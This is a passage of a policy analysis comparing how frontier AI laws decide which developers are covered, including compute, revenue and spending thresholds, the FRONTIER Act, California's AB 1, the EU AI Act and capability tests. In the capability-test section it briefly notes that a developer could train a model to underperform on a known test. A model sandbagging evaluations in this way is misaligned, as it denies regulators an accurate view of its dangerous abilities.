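Only the Legislature can change California's thresholds, though earlier proposals would have given that power to a state agency. An amended version of SB 1047, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, would have required a new Frontier Model Division to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly.

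Legislators removed that power in September 2025 and replaced it with the Department of Technology's report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this among the changes made in response to opponents. Leaving the decision to elected legislators has some justification, because the attorney general enforces SB 53 and would otherwise have helped decide which companies the office could sue.

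Updating the threshold through legislation is slow. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, so a bill based on the first report would probably not apply until 2028. If the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it will be 4.6 times as large by then as when the department made its recommendation. The Reason Foundation, which supports the law's narrow scope, also doubts whether the department's yearly recommendations will be enough to keep the threshold current.

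New York's RAISE Act gives its regulator, DIGIT, more power by letting it adopt regulations. But LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a regulation can generally clarify a definition in a statute, not override it. DIGIT could clarify how the two tests apply, but raising the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 would almost certainly require a new act. LawAI describes a middle course in which the legislature sets a broad definition and an agency issues a more detailed one that it can update.

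Illinois also wrote both numbers into its statute, so a change in California would not change the thresholds in New York or Illinois. Suppose California raised its compute threshold to 10^27 operations while New York and Illinois kept theirs. A lab with $600 million in revenue whose largest model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a framework in California, but it would still need one in New York and, from 2028, in Illinois.

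## Other ways to decide who is covered

Revenue thresholds miss labs that have no revenue, and a compute threshold cannot distinguish Kimi K2.5 from a harmless model trained with as much compute. Lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed other tests, based mainly on what a developer spends, how much money it has raised, or what its models can do.

### Counting what a developer spends

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It keeps the compute test of 10^26 operations, then sorts frontier developers into three tiers. Its revenue and spending figures are totals for the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

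| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

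The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The licensed organization also judges whether the framework is good enough. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy estimates in *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) that the top tier has about five companies.

A developer would work out its tier on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing lab could not stay in a lower tier until January, as it can in California. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework. A developer would reach $1 billion in 36 months by spending an average of about $28 million a month.

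The bill counts money paid or owed for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. A company cannot lower its total by spreading a cost over several years in its accounts, but it still has to decide how much of a shared cost belongs to development. Suppose a lab buys $2 billion of chips and uses them 45% of the time for training and the rest of the time to answer customers' queries. Its development spending on the chips is $900 million, just short of the threshold. If it used them for training 50% of the time, that spending would be $1 billion and the lab would reach the threshold.

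Outsiders would struggle to check that split. Listed companies publish their research budgets but rarely say how much goes to AI, and private companies usually publish neither figure. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the law, but Parshall points out that it gives this official no money and no power to demand documents. Registration fees would pay only for the registration system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's many other tasks, which include licensing the outside organizations and reviewing incident reports. The independent auditors could see a developer's records, but a developer would hire an auditor only after accepting that it belonged in the large tier.

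Because the bill counts spending on any kind of AI, it could put companies in the large tier for work unrelated to frontier models. A carmaker that spent $1 billion on self-driving software would be a large frontier developer if it also trained one language model just above 10^26 operations. But a software company with $5 billion in yearly revenue, one such model and $300 million in AI spending over three years would stay in the lowest tier. California requires that company to publish a framework, so the federal test is better at sparing companies for which frontier AI is a sideline.

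The federal definition of an affiliate also needs to be fixed. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary," so, read literally, it excludes a parent that owns a lab directly. SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control, and the federal drafters probably meant to do the same.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Parshall and Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, both want to allow the compute threshold to be lowered too as algorithms improve.

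According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The summary gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the laws this clause targets, so the federal test could replace the states' tests. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

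### Why the federal bill dropped the $500 million test

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft set its tiers by revenue alone. A large frontier developer had to have more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and an ordinary frontier developer more than $50 million, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the state laws have no revenue minimum for the lower tier.

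A lab with no sales could therefore have trained a model of any size without having to report even serious incidents. Parshall called this the "Ilya loophole," after Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

The sponsors have not directly explained why they changed the test. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, credits seven weeks of feedback and mentions changes to preemption, auditing and reporting, but not to the thresholds. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said that tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" would spare smaller innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Parshall made his criticism within days after the bill was introduced, too late to have shaped it, though others may have raised the same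 point earlier. A spending test could appeal to both sides because it could cover labs that rely on investors' money and exclude companies with high sales but small AI programs.

The new bill only partly closes the loophole. A lab with no sales would have to report critical safety incidents and, if it released a model, publish a transparency report. But the $50 million revenue condition would still exempt it from the framework, the audit and the registry, however much it spent. A lab in the lowest tier that releases nothing would not have to publish anything, so Parshall is too optimistic in expecting the bill to reveal what Safe Superintelligence has been doing.

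King raises the same problem for the top tier, since a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything. He would put a developer in that tier if it passed either the revenue or the spending threshold. But then a bank with $5 billion in revenue over three years would need the most intensive assessment as soon as it trained one model above 10^26 operations. Congress could avoid both problems by deleting the revenue condition and keeping the spending one.

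The gap could also be smaller than it looks, because the bill does not define gross revenue. A lab that keeps $2 billion of investors' money in an account paying 4% earns $80 million a year in interest. Federal small-business size rules count interest as part of a company's receipts. If the same approach applied here, the lab would pass $50 million in about eight months without selling anything.

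### California's AB 1

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. Under her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a large frontier developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, regardless of its revenue.

The bill would also have the state assign evaluators to work inside each large frontier developer. These developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and report critical safety incidents within 24 hours.

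The $100 million threshold is low for a company that trains frontier models. Research spending normally includes salaries, which New York's repealed training-cost test left out. If a training run costs $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, paying 60 people $500,000 each brings the total to $100 million. Most companies would probably exceed the threshold in any year they trained such a model, so few developers would remain in the lower tier. More would fall below the threshold as compute became cheaper.

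A yearly figure can also drop quickly. A lab that spent $150 million in the year it trained a model and $60 million in the next could leave the upper tier while millions of people still used the model. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month total would smooth out such changes.

AB 1 counts only frontier AI work, so the carmaker's self-driving software would not push it over the threshold. But separating out this work requires more bookkeeping. If engineers develop a training method that their company uses for both a frontier model and a small translation model, someone has to decide how much of their pay to count. California would have to rely on the company's own records, and the evaluators could inspect them only once the company was in the upper tier.

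### Regulating the company instead of the model

The FRONTIER Act and AB 1 use spending to sort companies that have already trained a frontier model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and proposes making the company itself the target of regulation. Its sample statute has no compute test. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research toward general AI with abilities comparable to or greater than a typical person's. It would also cover anyone planning to spend that much in the current year, so a new lab could have duties before it trained its first large model. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration.

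They begin their case against compute thresholds with o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024. It improved on earlier models through reinforcement learning and by taking more time to work out each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

They also expect training compute to become harder to define. If a model kept learning after its release, every use of it might count as training. Or a developer might use a frontier model to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a second model below the threshold. A law would have to specify whether the second model inherits the first one's status, and states could differ on this even if their statutes used the same compute threshold.

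Ball and Ramakrishnan want both the coverage test and the duties to focus on the company, because some risks do not come from any single model. A spy could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, for example if one could act on its own but lacked the knowledge of biological weapons that a weaker model had.

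They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because its decisions can make a safe financial product risky overnight, but they approve drugs one at a time because a maker's later decisions rarely make a drug that has already left the factory more dangerous. SB 53 already borrows from bank regulation by requiring frameworks to cover a developer's security and internal governance, but the law still applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model.

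A company-based test should need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies and the size of their budgets change more slowly than training methods. Legislators without technical training can also understand it more easily. The regulator would still need access to research accounts, and it would have to decide which projects aim at human-level abilities. A company that spent $1 billion and failed to build anything advanced would face the same rules as a successful one, but this would be tolerable because such a company can afford to write a framework. The bigger weakness is that the test would exempt a developer that matched the leaders' results at a fraction of their cost.

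### A threshold of 10^25 operations

Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress in October 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." 24/7 Wall St. took him to mean that it could cover start-ups far below 10^25 operations, but a compute threshold at that level would exclude them. His objection is stronger if he meant that falling prices would let more companies reach the threshold. If compute became 30% cheaper each year, 10^25 operations would cost about $1.7 million in 2028, which many start-ups could afford.

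A lower compute threshold would burden small companies less if the law also had a second test, such as revenue. If California lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 and kept its revenue test, a start-up with $40 million in revenue would have only the lower tier's duties. Under a bill that used compute alone, the start-up would have the same duties as Google.

Lowering the threshold would require no new kind of measurement, but regulators would have to follow roughly ten times as many models, based on Epoch AI's mid-2025 counts. Outsiders could check some of the additional models fairly easily, because developers more often publish parameter and token counts for models of this size.

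The lower threshold would also cover models that nobody now considers dangerous, such as Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B from 2024, but it would not cover the much more capable Kimi K2.5.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, but can then try to rebut the presumption. The classification depends on whether the model has "high-impact capabilities," which the act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation explains. Nvidia could therefore argue that Nemotron-4 340B no longer belongs in the systemic-risk category.

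CSIS notes that the Commission can also designate a smaller model that poses systemic risk. The AI Act requires it to consider evidence such as the model's benchmark results, size and number of users, including whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. The Commission could use this power to cover Kimi K2.5 without lowering the threshold for everyone else.

The EU's rules cover much the same dangers as California's SB 53. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the EU's code of practice focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. SB 53 has no direct counterpart to the harmful manipulation category.

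This flexibility takes more work to administer than a fixed threshold. The Commission needs staff who can judge technical evidence, and it may have to defend its decisions in court. A company that trains a model with fewer than 10^25 operations cannot be sure that the Commission won't apply the duties to it anyway. A company with an outdated model above the threshold has to prepare a rebuttal or accept duties meant for more capable systems.

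Another difficulty with comparing models to the current leaders is that a model can fall behind them without becoming less dangerous. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2028, but by then its developer could show that it was far behind the best models. The Commission would have to consider how dangerous the model is as well as how it ranks.

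### Valuation, capital and headcount

Another way to reach labs without sales is to look at their investors' money. Alexander Oldham's proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), would treat a company as large if it met any two of six conditions:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI making up a substantial part of the company's value or operations;
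- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from products or services that use AI;
- an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

The company would also need substantial research operations in California and sole control of a sufficiently capable AI system. A new state commission would decide what counted as sufficiently capable.

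Under this test, a well-funded lab could not avoid coverage just by delaying its first sale. Safe Superintelligence has raised at least $2 billion, so it would need to meet only one more condition, and Parshall puts its valuation at $32 billion. Z.ai would probably not be covered, despite its $65 billion valuation, because it has no known research center in California.

Valuation is an awkward basis for legal duties. A private company's valuation usually comes from its latest sale of shares, which may be a year old, while a listed company's changes daily. If a company worth $11 billion lost 10% of its value in a market fall, it could stop meeting the condition without changing its models. Capital raised is steadier, and regulators can check it against investment documents. But it fits start-ups better than companies such as Google, which can pay for AI research out of profits.

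The size conditions would also capture many ordinary technology companies. A software maker worth $12 billion with $600 million in sales of products that use AI meets two of them, even if it has never trained a model. The sole-control requirement would exclude this company if it only bought access to someone else's system, but it might be covered if it adapted an open-weight model and kept the result private.

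The initiative exempts AI systems whose weights the developer has released for unrestricted use. A company that met the definition would have to assess the risks before releasing the weights, but a lab that had always published its models might never meet it.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability test would measure something much closer to the danger. King suggests using one alongside the compute test, so that a model below 10^26 operations would still count as a frontier model if it scored high enough on any of several benchmarks chosen by the Department of Commerce. The Center for Data Innovation argues the tests should measure the abilities behind the risks the law addresses.

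General tests would be a poor substitute. Until the commission set its own standard, Oldham's initiative would accept any system that could pass licensing exams in at least three of five professions, including law, medicine and accounting. A company that built an assistant for lawyers and accountants could meet that test even if its product could not cause a catastrophe.

A more relevant standard might use capability tests like those the British and American governments ran on Kimi K3. For example, a law could cover any model that can complete a simulated attack on a company network at least once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 would have qualified, although it is probably below the compute threshold.

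A regulator can repeat such a test on any publicly available model. Open-weight models are the easiest to check, because their developers cannot block the tester's requests. The runs are cheap, at no more than about $85 each in AISI's tests of long network attacks. The larger expense would be hiring experts to design private tests and write new ones when models improve or the questions leak.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise three objections to covering developers based on whether their models have dangerous capabilities. Researchers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. The capabilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Finally, developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one would make them subject to the law.

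Having the government run the tests would reduce the last problem for released models, but not for models a company used only internally, unless the law gave testers access. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test. A capability test therefore works better as an addition to the compute test than as a replacement for it.

A fixed score would cover more developers every year. Open-weight models have recently matched the best closed models within about four to eight months, so an exceptional score can soon become common. Small companies that downloaded and adapted one of these models would then have a model that met the score too. Lawmakers could avoid burdening them by giving the duties to the original developer, unless a later company had made the model substantially more dangerous.

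### Standards for every AI company

The state report that California Governor Newsom released in November 2026 takes a different approach. His announcement calls for independent testing and for "baseline standards that all AI companies must follow."

Read literally, this would cover every AI company, with no threshold. Nobody would have to count operations or trace affiliates, and a developer could not avoid coverage by distilling another company's model or delaying its sales. But California would have to define "AI company" and supervise a very large number of them. The New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models, or a company like it in California, could have to get its models independently tested for a danger they plainly do not pose.

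California has started building capacity for more testing. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Even so, the state would probably have to adjust the standards to the risk, and it would then need another criterion to decide which companies faced the stricter ones.

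Some of the report's other proposals already imply a narrower group of developers. One would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That power would matter mainly for the most advanced labs, so California might end up with different coverage tests for different duties.

### Three developers under each test

The three invented companies below make the tests easier to compare. None has affiliates, and all do research in California and offer their models in the EU. Their revenue and spending are spread evenly over 36 months.

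| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: established company | $10 billion | $15 billion | 5 × 10^26 operations |
| B: lab funded by investors | None | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10^26 operations |
| C: open-weight developer | $150 million | $400 million | 3 × 10^25 operations |

The next table shows whether each developer would face the main safety duties attached to each test. It assumes that all the AI spending is on general-purpose models, that AB 1 keeps SB 53's compute test, and that C allows unrestricted use of its weights.

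| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state laws | Yes | No, basic duties only | No duties |
| June 2026 federal draft | Yes | No duties | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, top tier | No, basic duties only | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act, if either revenue or spending were enough | Yes, top tier | Yes, middle tier | No duties |
| AB 1 | Yes | Yes | No duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Yes | No | No |
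| 10^25 operations, with no second test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Ballot initiative | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability test | Probably | Probably | Depends on its score |
| Standards for all AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

B escapes the current revenue test because it has no sales. It also escapes the middle tier of the FRONTIER Act because it does not meet the $50 million revenue condition, even though it has spent $500 million more than that tier requires. AB 1 covers B because its test uses only spending. Whether a spending test covers B also depends on the size of the threshold, since B spends $500 million a year, half the amount in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample.

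C spends about $133 million a year, above AB 1's $100 million threshold, but it has no duties under AB 1 because it has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The state laws and both versions of the federal bill exclude C under the same compute test, so no change to their dollar figures would cover it.

If C had used 6 × 10^24 operations, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, a threshold of 10^25 would not cover it either. Only an EU-style designation, a capability test or a rule for every AI company could then cover it. The first two require a regulator to judge individual models, which takes more work than comparing a number with a threshold. A state could limit that work by using a spending test for companies like B and designating only the few models below 10^26 operations that tests had shown to be dangerous.
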